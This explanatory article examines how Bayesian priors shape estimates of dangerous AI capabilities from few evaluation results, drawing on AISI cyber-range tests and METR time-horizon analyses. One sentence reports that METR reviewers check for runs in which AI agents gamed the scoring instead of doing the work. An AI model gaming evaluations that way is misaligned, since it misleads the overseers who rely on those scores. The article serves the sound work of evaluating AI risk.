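# Choosing priors for estimates of dangerous AI capabilities from few evaluation results

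## What is being estimated, and what does a prior add?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm. The usual examples are helping a person with little training make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks without human direction. AI developers and a few outside bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these evaluations on the developers' newest models before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections.

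Tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive, so evaluators often have very few results, such as ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, a handful of long tasks, or one small trial with human volunteers. To get from these results to a probability, evaluators also need a view of how probable the different answers were before the test, which statisticians call the prior. Most reasonable priors lead to similar estimates when there are thousands of results, but they may not when there are only ten.

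### What a threshold triggers

Evaluations matter because developers have attached consequences to their results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls these arrangements if-then commitments. A developer agrees in advance to take some step, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a system reaches a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must have them while still in development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit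 previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems with no human involved, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced its first Critical model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had earlier thought only that the model, Astra, might reach the level, and then gathered more evidence. Some came from automated benchmarks, including a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in the browser component V8. Some came from expert-led tests, in which Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its hardened browser opened a single file. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. (As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety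 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August, OpenAI was revising the framework at the time, but the September decision applied the two conditions almost word for word.)

A developer that fails to notice its model has crossed a capability threshold may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised. If it wrongly concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it holds back a useful product, and in cybersecurity many of the people this hinders are defenders.

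### Why there are so few results

Comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes a few days' work, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. But such benchmarks are often only loosely related to real harm. Testing for a specific skill that experts regard as the obstacle to an attack can take a couple of weeks, and longer if early findings need following up.

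The most direct tests simulate a large part of the attack. When the worry is that an AI model could help novices, the test is a trial with human participants. The organisers recruit people without the relevant training, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary online resources, and compare how well the two groups do at technical tasks. The sample size is the number of participants, and each one needs time, supervision and perhaps a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model.

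Tests without human participants have a different limit, which is the time they take. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and grades each task by how long a human expert needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one evaluation runs the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in total. This takes a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

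Very few of a thousand runs are on tasks long enough to test the newest models. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR put the time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR called measurements in that range "unstable". METR (2026) also timed human experts on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest.

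Repeated runs on the same tasks do not make up for having few tasks. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If results on long tasks follow the same pattern, six runs on each of five tasks do not provide thirty independent pieces of evidence about long tasks in general, because the sixth run on a task that the agent always fails adds very little information.

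AISI's main example of a long test is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for the next best model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later testing, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI usually gave the newest models in 2026 ten attempts, though it used other counts for older ones. It had only two simulated networks of this kind.

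### A success rate is not a threshold crossing

What do 3 successes in 10 tell anyone? It depends on which of two unknowns the question concerns.

One unknown is the success rate, which is the probability that a system succeeds on a trial of a stated kind. A trial is a single scored attempt at one evaluation task. For instance, the success rate might be the probability that this version of Mythos Preview, with these tools and this computing budget, completes all 32 steps of "The Last Ones". Nobody observes this probability directly. The observed 30% is evidence about it, but the true rate could easily be 20% or 45%.

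The other unknown, whether the system has crossed the capability threshold, is binary. A 30% success rate does not mean a 30% probability that it has. Attackers can often try again, so a 30% success rate at a sufficiently realistic attack might leave no doubt that the system has crossed the threshold. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at a classroom exercise might still be far below it.

OpenAI separates a model's test scores from the decision about whether it has crossed a capability threshold. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed the capability threshold. An internal committee then reviews the scores with all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and reaches what the framework calls a "holistic judgment". The committee would still need to make that judgment even if it knew the model's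 exact success rate.

Linking the two unknowns requires a further assumption about how success on test tasks relates to harm in the world. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and the simulated attacker started with access to the network. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. These differences suggest that test scores overstate what the model can do in the real world. But the scores may also understate it, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), so a better-funded attacker might get more out of it.

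Human trials have this difficulty too, since the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that there was no agreed method for turning the results of even the most realistic simulation into a figure for real-world risk. More trials of the same kind would make the estimated success rate more precise but would not solve this problem. Anyone who wants a probability of a threshold crossing has to include a judgment about how trial results relate to real-world risk, and it is better to state that judgment openly.

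### How a prior and the results combine

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Each possible value of the unknown has a prior, which is its probability before the test, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results if that value were the true one. Multiplying the two for each value and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each value after the test.

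For a yes-or-no unknown the theorem has a convenient form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if the system has crossed the threshold, divided by their probability if it has not. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that a model has crossed the threshold. The model then produces a result that is five times as probable if it has crossed as if it has not. Multiplying the starting odds by five gives 5 to 4, or about 56%. The test provides the factor of five, but the starting odds are the analyst's prior and can't come from that test.

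A success rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a whole distribution. The standard choice is a Beta prior, written Beta(a, b), which gives a success rate p a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

Its mean is a/(a + b). The choice is popular because the arithmetic is so easy. If the trials are independent and share the same success rate, the likelihood of s successes and f failures is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying the two expressions just adds the exponents, and the posterior is another Beta distribution:

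Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f)

The prior therefore acts like a record of earlier trials, with *a* successes and *b* failures. Its concentration, *a* + *b*, is the number of trials the prior is equivalent to.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every success rate as equally probable. Updating it on the 3 successes in 10 trials from the attack range gives a posterior of Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 7) = Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 4/12, or one third. This is slightly above the observed 30% because the prior has a mean of one half and carries the weight of two trials, compared with the ten real ones. The remaining uncertainty can be expressed as a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with 95% posterior probability. Here it runs from about 11% to 61%.

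That interval is wide, and it covers only the success rate on this one range. The assumption of independent trials with a common success rate is fairly reasonable for ten runs of the same model on the same network. It would be much less reasonable for ten runs spread over several tasks, because METR found that agents tend to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time.

### Why one success settles more than many failures

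A genuine success has zero likelihood under the hypothesis that the system cannot do the task at all, so by Bayes' theorem a single one rules out that hypothesis, whatever its prior probability. After Mythos Preview first completed "The Last Ones", the only open questions about its performance on that test were how often it would succeed and under what conditions. A scoring error or a trick that exploits the scoring is not a genuine success, which is one reason METR has people review suspicious runs. A genuine success shows that the system can do the tested task, but not that it can carry out every similar attack.

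Failures cannot rule out any success rate p below 1, because the probability of f failures in a row, (1−p)^f, is always above zero. A system that succeeds one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A null result, meaning an evaluation in which the dangerous capability did not appear, therefore makes high success rates improbable, but low ones remain plausible, and for some kinds of attack even a low rate would be dangerous.

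This is true even if the test is perfect. In practice, failures can also reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the prompting, tools and fine-tuning evaluators used didn't bring out what the system can do. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest narrow cyber tasks but failed at least once on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt. OpenAI treats any one-off attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use. Failures are still evidence against a capability, but their strength depends on how likely the test was to miss it.

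## How far does the prior decide the conclusion when results are few?

Suppose an AI system attempts a simulated cyberattack ten times and fails every time. The evaluators want to conclude that its success rate is below 1%. Even at 1%, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) make claims of this form in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. For each prompt in a benchmark, they compute the posterior probability that a language model shows some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, more often than a chosen threshold. The same calculation works for the ten failed attacks. If the attempts are independent, all have the same success rate, and never fail because of poor elicitation, then any disagreement between analysts comes from their priors.

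### Ten failures and a 1% claim

Suppose one analyst uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), while another doubts that the system can carry out the attack and uses a sceptical prior, Beta(1, 99). The sceptical prior has a mean of 1% and acts like an earlier record of one success and 99 failures.

For any prior of the form Beta(1, b), the probability that the success rate p lies below some level x is

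P(p < x) = 1 − (1 − x)^b

Each failure adds 1 to b. Ten failures therefore turn a Beta(1, 1) prior into Beta(1, 11), and the probability that the rate is below 1% becomes 1 − 0.99^11, or 10.5%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the same ten failures give Beta(1, 109), and that probability becomes 1 − 0.99^109, or 66.6%.

| Prior | Probability that p < 1%, before testing | After 10 failures | After 100 failures | Failures needed for 95% |
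|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% | 10.5% | 63.8% | 298 |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 99) | 63.0% | 66.6% | 86.5% | 200 |

After ten failures, the analyst with the uniform prior still thinks the claim is probably false, while the sceptic still thinks it is probably true. The test raised the sceptic's probability by less than four percentage points. If the sceptic reported only the final 66.6%, a reader might think the test led to that conclusion, when the sceptic was almost as confident before it.

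Both analysts reach 95% when b plus the number of new failures is 299, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. The uniform prior counts as one of those failures and the sceptical prior as 99, so the analysts need 298 and 200 new failures respectively. A significance test uses no prior, so it requires 299 observed failures, and the stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same count. All of these requirements are at least twenty times AISI's usual ten attempts.

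The two analysts disagree about the strength of the evidence as well as the starting odds. Ten failures multiply the odds that the success rate is below 1% by about 11.6 under the uniform prior, but by only about 1.2 under the sceptical prior. The likelihood ratio depends on the prior because the claim and its opposite each cover many possible success rates. The ratio compares the average probability of ten failures under each, and the prior sets the weights in those averages. Among rates above 1%, the uniform prior puts most of its weight on large ones such as 30% or 70%, which ten failures nearly eliminate. The sceptical prior puts most of its weight on rates only slightly above 1%, and a system with a 2% success rate fails ten times in a row 82% of the time.

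Ten failures are enough to settle some questions. Under the uniform prior, they raise the probability that the success rate is below 50% from 50% to 99.95%, and the sceptic was already sure of it. The two analysts would therefore agree if the attack were only a concern when the system succeeded at least half the time. The choice between their priors decides the conclusion here because the claim concerns success rates too low for ten attempts to detect.

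If one of the ten attempts had succeeded, the posterior mean would be 2/12, or 16.7%, under the uniform prior and 2/110, or 1.8%, under the sceptical prior. The observed rate of 10% lies between them. Under the sceptical prior, this result would raise the mean by less than one percentage point, but it would lower the probability that the rate is below 1% from 63.0% to 29.7%, a much larger change than ten failures produce.

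### How much weight the prior keeps

For the posterior mean there is an exact formula for the prior's influence. Write c for the concentration, a + b. After s successes in n trials the posterior mean is (a + s)/(c + n), which splits into two parts:

posterior mean = [c/(c + n)] × (prior mean) + [n/(c + n)] × (observed success rate)

The posterior mean is thus a weighted average, and the prior's weight is

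concentration / (concentration + n)

| Concentration | Prior's weight at n = 10 | At n = 31 | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 76.3% | 50.0% |

The uniform prior has a concentration of 2, and the sceptical prior has a concentration of 100. With ten results, the sceptical prior therefore gets about nine-tenths of the weight in the estimate. Even a prior with a concentration of 20 would get twice the weight of those ten results.

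The case of 31 results comes from *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small program that predicts how an AI system will do on a new benchmark from at most 31 observed outcomes. Ergun and colleagues set the concentration at 2, which had the best overall score among the values they tried with their fitted prior means. If two analysts use the same concentration but different prior means, the gap between their estimates shrinks by exactly the factor in the table. Ergun and colleagues point out that, with a concentration of 2, changing the prior mean from 10% to 90% moves the estimate after 31 results by less than five percentage points. After ten results, the same change would move it by 13 points, or by 73 points if the concentration were 100.

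### Why averages settle before claims about small rates

A prior worth two trials generally does little harm to the posterior mean, as the top row of that table suggests, but it can do a lot of harm to a claim such as "below 1%".

The uniform and sceptical priors start with means of 50% and 1%. After ten failures the means are 8.3% and 0.9%, and after 100 failures they are 1.0% and 0.5%. The means are then only half a percentage point apart, but the two probabilities for the claim still differ by almost 23 points.

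A difference of half a percentage point is large when the threshold is 1%, even though it is tiny on a scale from 0 to 100%. Placing the success rate on the correct side of that threshold requires enough data to distinguish rates such as 0.5% and 2%. Ten failures in a row have a 95% probability if the rate is 0.5% and an 82% probability if it is 2%, so they hardly favour either rate. A hundred failures in a row are more informative, with probabilities of 61% and 13%. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) gives the general rule that the prior can strongly influence the posterior when the true probability is around 1/n or smaller, where n is the number of trials. For ten trials, that means any rate of about 10% or less.

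A prior with low concentration can still decide the conclusion. Beta(0.02, 1.98) has the same 1% mean as the sceptical prior, but its concentration is only 2, so after ten trials it has just 17% of the weight in the posterior mean. But a Beta prior whose first number is far below 1 puts most of its probability very close to zero. Under this one, the probability that the rate is below 1% is 93.0% before any test and 96.6% after ten failures. An analyst who wanted to meet a 95% standard with ten trials could do so by choosing this prior, and could fairly describe it as weak because its concentration is low.

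The same problem can arise when an analyst acts in good faith, because it seems natural to set a prior by choosing an expected success rate and a low concentration. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* reports that this method fails for rare events even when the prior mean equals the true rate, and proposes a method based on the prior's density instead. Before testing, an analyst should at least calculate the probability that the prior gives to the claim itself.

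When successes are rare, running more trials does not remove every effect of the prior. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) examines the probability that the true rate is higher than the observed rate after a single success. Under a uniform prior, this probability is 59% with three trials and rises towards 74% as the number of trials grows. The posterior's shape near zero depends on the sum of a, the beta prior's first parameter, and the number of successes. Further failures shrink the distribution towards zero without changing that shape, so two analysts who choose different values of a can agree that the rate is very low while their estimates still differ by a constant factor.

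A fixed threshold is easier, because both analysts will accept that the rate is below 1% after enough failures. Under some unusual priors, large samples do not give reliable estimates of rare events. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) gives an example in which the prior density falls to zero exponentially fast as the rate approaches zero. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the practical obstacle is the need to run several hundred trials.

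### Is any prior neutral?

If the prior matters this much, one could look for a prior that contains no opinion. Statisticians have proposed several, usually called "noninformative".

The uniform prior is the oldest and simplest. Its weakness is that it depends on the scale used to express the unknown. A prior that is uniform in the success rate p is not uniform in the odds of success, p/(1 − p), although both describe the same unknown. According to lecture slides by Agresti, the statistician R. A. Fisher raised this objection in 1956.

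The Jeffreys prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, avoids the problem. It gives each value of the unknown a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a result distinguishes that value from its neighbours. For one trial with success rate p the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the density is proportional to

p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). An analyst who applies Jeffreys's rule to the odds instead of the success rate ends up with the same probabilities. But the result is far from flat in p. The density is highest near 0 and 1, and the prior gives a 6.4% probability to success rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior.

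Kerman proposed a third default, Beta(1/3, 1/3), and called it neutral because it leaves about half the posterior probability on each side of the observed success rate. After one success in 40 trials, the probability that the true rate is above the observed 2.5% is 50.8% under this prior, 57.0% under the Jeffreys prior and 72.6% under the uniform prior.

The ten failures give very different results under these defaults:

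| Prior | Probability that p < 1%, before testing | After 10 failures | After 100 failures | Failures needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% | 10.5% | 63.8% | 298 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 6.4% | 35.0% | 84.4% | 191 |
| Kerman's, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 12.2% | 50.8% | 90.5% | 147 |

With the Jeffreys prior, the claim reaches 95% probability after 191 failures, compared with 200 for the sceptical Beta(1, 99) prior. An analyst who replaced the sceptical prior with this standard default to seem impartial would therefore make the claim slightly easier to establish at the 95% level.

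Kerman's prior normally balances the posterior around the observed success rate, but it cannot do so when there are no successes, because the observed rate is then zero and no success rate can be lower. Kerman acknowledges this, and treats "noninformative" as a convention because all of these priors add some information, most visibly when there are no successes.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* by looking at the 95% upper limit, the value that the success rate falls below with 95% posterior probability. They varied a in the prior Beta(a, a) between 0 and 1. After no successes in ten trials, the upper limit ranged from nearly zero to 23.8%, and the uniform prior (a = 1) gave the highest limit. They argued that an analysis cannot count as objective when respectable "noninformative" priors lead to such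 different answers.

One reason to choose the uniform prior anyway is that it conforms to the rule of three, a rule of thumb that puts the 95% upper limit at 3/n after n trials with no events. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed that only one other common noninformative prior does so, and they therefore favoured the uniform prior within that group. This is a good reason to prefer it if the analyst wants a default that agrees with a standard calculation that uses no prior, but it does not show that the uniform prior describes what anyone believes.

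Winkler and colleagues argued that a symmetric prior is absurd for most rare events, because it puts half its probability on rates above 50%. In their example, doctors give a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays) to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. With the same data, a prior with that mean, which also allowed for a rate several times higher, gave an upper limit of 0.11%, lower by a factor of 16. How far to trust the lower limit depends on how closely the new agent resembles the old one.

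### A flat prior on each of ten stages

The dependence on scale becomes extreme when an attack has several stages. Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed. The evaluators have no particular view about any of them, so they give each stage's success rate its own independent uniform prior. If the stages also succeed or fail independently given their rates, the end-to-end success rate is the product of the ten stage rates. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the prior mean for the whole attack is

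(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

or about 0.1%. The full distribution is even more lopsided. Before any test, it gives a 98.0% probability that the end-to-end rate is below 1%. A uniform prior placed directly on the end-to-end rate gives that claim a probability of 1%. Both sets of evaluators could say that they had assumed nothing.

Most of the error comes from treating the ten rates as independent. A system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too. If all ten stages shared one success rate with a uniform prior, the mean end-to-end rate would be 1/11, or 9.1%, about ninety times higher than with independent priors. With independent uniform priors on the 32 steps of AISI's simulated corporate network, the mean chance of completing the attack would have been about one in four billion, but Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of its first 10 attempts.

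Good results at every stage do not fully correct this. Suppose the system completes all ten stages in ten runs out of ten. Each stage then has a posterior mean of 11/12, or 91.7%, which seems reasonable. But the posterior mean for the whole attack is (11/12)^10, or 42%, even though the system never failed. The prior lowers the estimate slightly at each stage, and these reductions compound over the ten stages.

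A flat prior can also imply a high risk before anyone has tested the system. If the prior on the success rate of a single attempt is uniform, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten attempts has a prior mean of 10/11, or 91%.

Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012), in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, point out that a spread-out prior on each component can imply a highly informative prior on the quantity of interest, and that users often do not notice. In reply, *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* reworks their four examples under other priors, finds the posteriors stable overall, and concludes that the danger is smaller than it sounds. That stability does not extend to a null result on a multi-stage attack. After ten end-to-end failures, the uniform prior on the whole attack gives a 10.5% probability that the rate is below 1%. The uniform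 priors on the stages gave 98.0% before the test, and failures can only raise that figure.

For a multi-stage attack, evaluators should calculate what their priors for each stage imply about the attack as a whole. If they would never have defended the result as a direct estimate, they should change the stage-level priors, usually by allowing the stages' success rates to rise and fall together.

### When a uniform prior is conservative

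The uniform prior remains a common default in AI evaluation. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing Pass@k, a popular score for language models that estimates the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, with a posterior mean and a measure of its uncertainty. They recommend the uniform prior as "a conservative and reproducible starting point".

Their purpose is to rank models. They ran up to 80 trials per question on four sets of competition mathematics problems and checked how quickly each scoring method settled on a stable order. For right-or-wrong answers and N trials per question, the posterior mean under a uniform prior is

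(1 + N × average accuracy) / (N + 2)

The formula is increasing and the same for every model, so it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy does. For ranking, "conservative" is a fair description, because the prior cannot favour one model over another, anyone can reproduce the result, and the formula slightly narrows the gaps between models.

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually measures one model's success rate, and the formula pulls every such score towards 50%. It turns zero successes in ten into 8.3%, which is too high for a model that cannot do the task. If the worry is missing a dangerous capability, that error is on the safe side. Ten successes in ten become 91.7%, which errs on the unsafe side by understating the ability of a model that never fails.

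Winkler and colleagues describe a medical case in which a cautious assumption about a test lowered the estimated risk of a disorder. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family wanted to know how likely she was to have the disorder. The rule of three gave 0.023% as the highest plausible false-positive rate, and with that figure the probability was 1.8%. With a prior based on expert advice and what they knew about the test, it was 5.3%, almost three times higher. The first estimate was lower because assuming a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. Winkler and colleagues concluded that analysts should put their honest beliefs into the prior and keep caution for the decision.

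Hariri and colleagues also allow priors other than the uniform one. In a simulation, they used results from an earlier version of a model as the prior for a new version. A few earlier trials improved the ranking, but too many made it worse once the new version had enough results of its own. They warn that people could misuse their method by cherry-picking priors to exaggerate performance, and they ask anyone who supplies their own prior to document it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may instead want to understate performance, since a prior concentrated near zero makes its model look safer.

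## What has the choice of prior changed in published evaluations?

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Blockchain News gave the 95% confidence interval as 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes after METR corrected an error in its statistical model, a term in the fitting procedure that acted as a prior.

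### A penalty that worked as a prior

METR fits a curve to each AI model's passes and failures. The curve relates the model's success rate p to the time t that a human expert needs for the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

In terms of odds, the same curve is simpler:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds, while with a slope of 0, length makes no difference.

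The standard way to fit such a curve is to choose the h and β that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising the logarithm of the likelihood. Until 3 March, METR's program maximised something slightly different:

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

Statisticians call the subtracted term a regularisation penalty, and often add one to stop a fit from chasing noise. To see why it amounts to a prior, start from Bayes' theorem in logarithms, where the log of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, plus a constant. If the prior on β is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance v, its log is −β²/(2v) plus a constant. Dividing METR's formula by C, which does not change where the maximum lies, gives

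log-likelihood − β²/C

The two expressions match when v = C/2 = 5. METR's program was therefore finding the peak of a posterior under a Gaussian prior that treated a slope of zero as the most plausible value. A slope of zero would mean that an AI model does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks, which nobody believes. METR later wrote that pulling the slope towards zero "was not well motivated".

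With a variance of 5, this prior should be weak. METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.2 gives nearly the same density to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The results of 230 tasks should have far outweighed it. But removing the penalty changed recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the data probably had much less weight in the actual fit than in the published formula. This is possible because METR states the formula only up to a constant factor. For example, if the program scaled the task weights to add up to 1, then with C = 10 all the runs together would have had the weight of ten trials.

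### Why flatter curves lengthened the longest horizons

The penalty made every curve a little flatter, but the effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the model was. A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and its 50% point falls among long tasks, where there are few data. A flatter curve falls more slowly from that upper part and reaches 50% at longer tasks. For a weak model, the data mainly determine the lower part, and a flatter curve puts the 50% point at shorter tasks.

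For strong models, small changes in slope greatly affect the estimated 50% time horizon. Suppose the data fix an 80% success rate on tasks of 70 minutes, roughly the corrected figure for Opus 4.6. The curve then reaches 50% at 11.8 hours with a slope of 0.6 and at 13.9 hours with a slope of 0.56. A 7% reduction in the slope therefore lengthens the horizon by 18%, about the size of METR's correction.

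METR also tried changing several assumptions besides the penalty. In one test, it started by pulling each AI model's slope towards the average, which makes more sense than pulling it towards zero, and found that predictions improved the harder it pulled. It then tried the limiting case, in which all the models share a single slope. This amounts to an extremely strong prior under which the models' slopes cannot differ.

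METR scored each version of the curve by fitting it to all but one family of similar tasks and predicting the results on the remaining family. The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. It also put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, so this strong prior moved the estimate further than the mistaken penalty had, and in the opposite direction.

| Analysis of METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
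|---|---|
| With the penalty on the slope | about 14.5 hours |
| Without the penalty | 11 h 59 min |
| Without the penalty, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Without the penalty, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Without the penalty, unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

The strangest result is in the third row, where counting the model's failures on short tasks as passes lowers its horizon by a quarter. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there are very improbable under a steep curve. The fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks, so a model can get a longer horizon by occasionally failing a trivial task.

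The fifth row accounts for METR's uncertainty about how long its tasks take people. Some of the tasks listed as longest are probably there only because someone overestimated their length. METR simulated the effect of adding more error to the task lengths and extrapolated back to no error, but considers the result very uncertain. The last row excludes the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the drop in the estimate mostly shows how much a few tasks can change it.

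A developer with a capability threshold at ten hours would have concluded from the first two rows that Opus 4.6 was above it, and from the other four that it was below. The predictive test favours the shared slope but does not settle the matter, because several other curves did nearly as well and the test averages over all tasks, most of them far shorter than ten hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. These results do not settle the matter either, because they could fit any horizon in the table.

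METR's confidence interval covered all of these figures. Cotra reports that it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours after the correction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval mainly reflects the choice of tasks, which METR considers a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The mistaken penalty had a smaller effect than this change of tasks, but it shifted the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction, and running more attempts at the same short tasks would not have exposed it.

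Later reanalyses changed the estimates again. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates predicted held-out results better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it averages completion times. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own alternatives lowered them. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon,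 but a capability threshold usually depends on the level one model has reached.

### Four futures from one set of results

Forecasts also need an assumption about the shape of future growth. An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, with models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared four shapes. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns an ability to each test-taker (here, each AI model) and a difficulty to each question. The reanalysis modeled the AI models' average ability as rising with release date along a straight line (which means exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic curve, a power law, or a curve that levels off.

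The four curves fitted about equally well, each with a Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities) of about 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. Under the curve that levels off, AI models almost never reach a time horizon of one month, while under the other three they eventually pass any horizon. Some forecasters associate fully automated programming with a horizon of 125 years, meaning tasks that would take one person that long. An equal mixture of the quadratic and power-law curves gave an average date of about April 2031 for reaching that horizon at an 80% success rate, and the straight line gave a date about 1.7 years later.

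The data do little to separate the curves, so the forecast depends heavily on how plausible the analyst found each one beforehand. An analyst who gave each of the four an equal prior probability, and saw no reason in the fits to change it, would put the chance of ever reaching a one-month horizon at no more than about 75%, while one who had ruled out levelling off would put it at nearly 100%.

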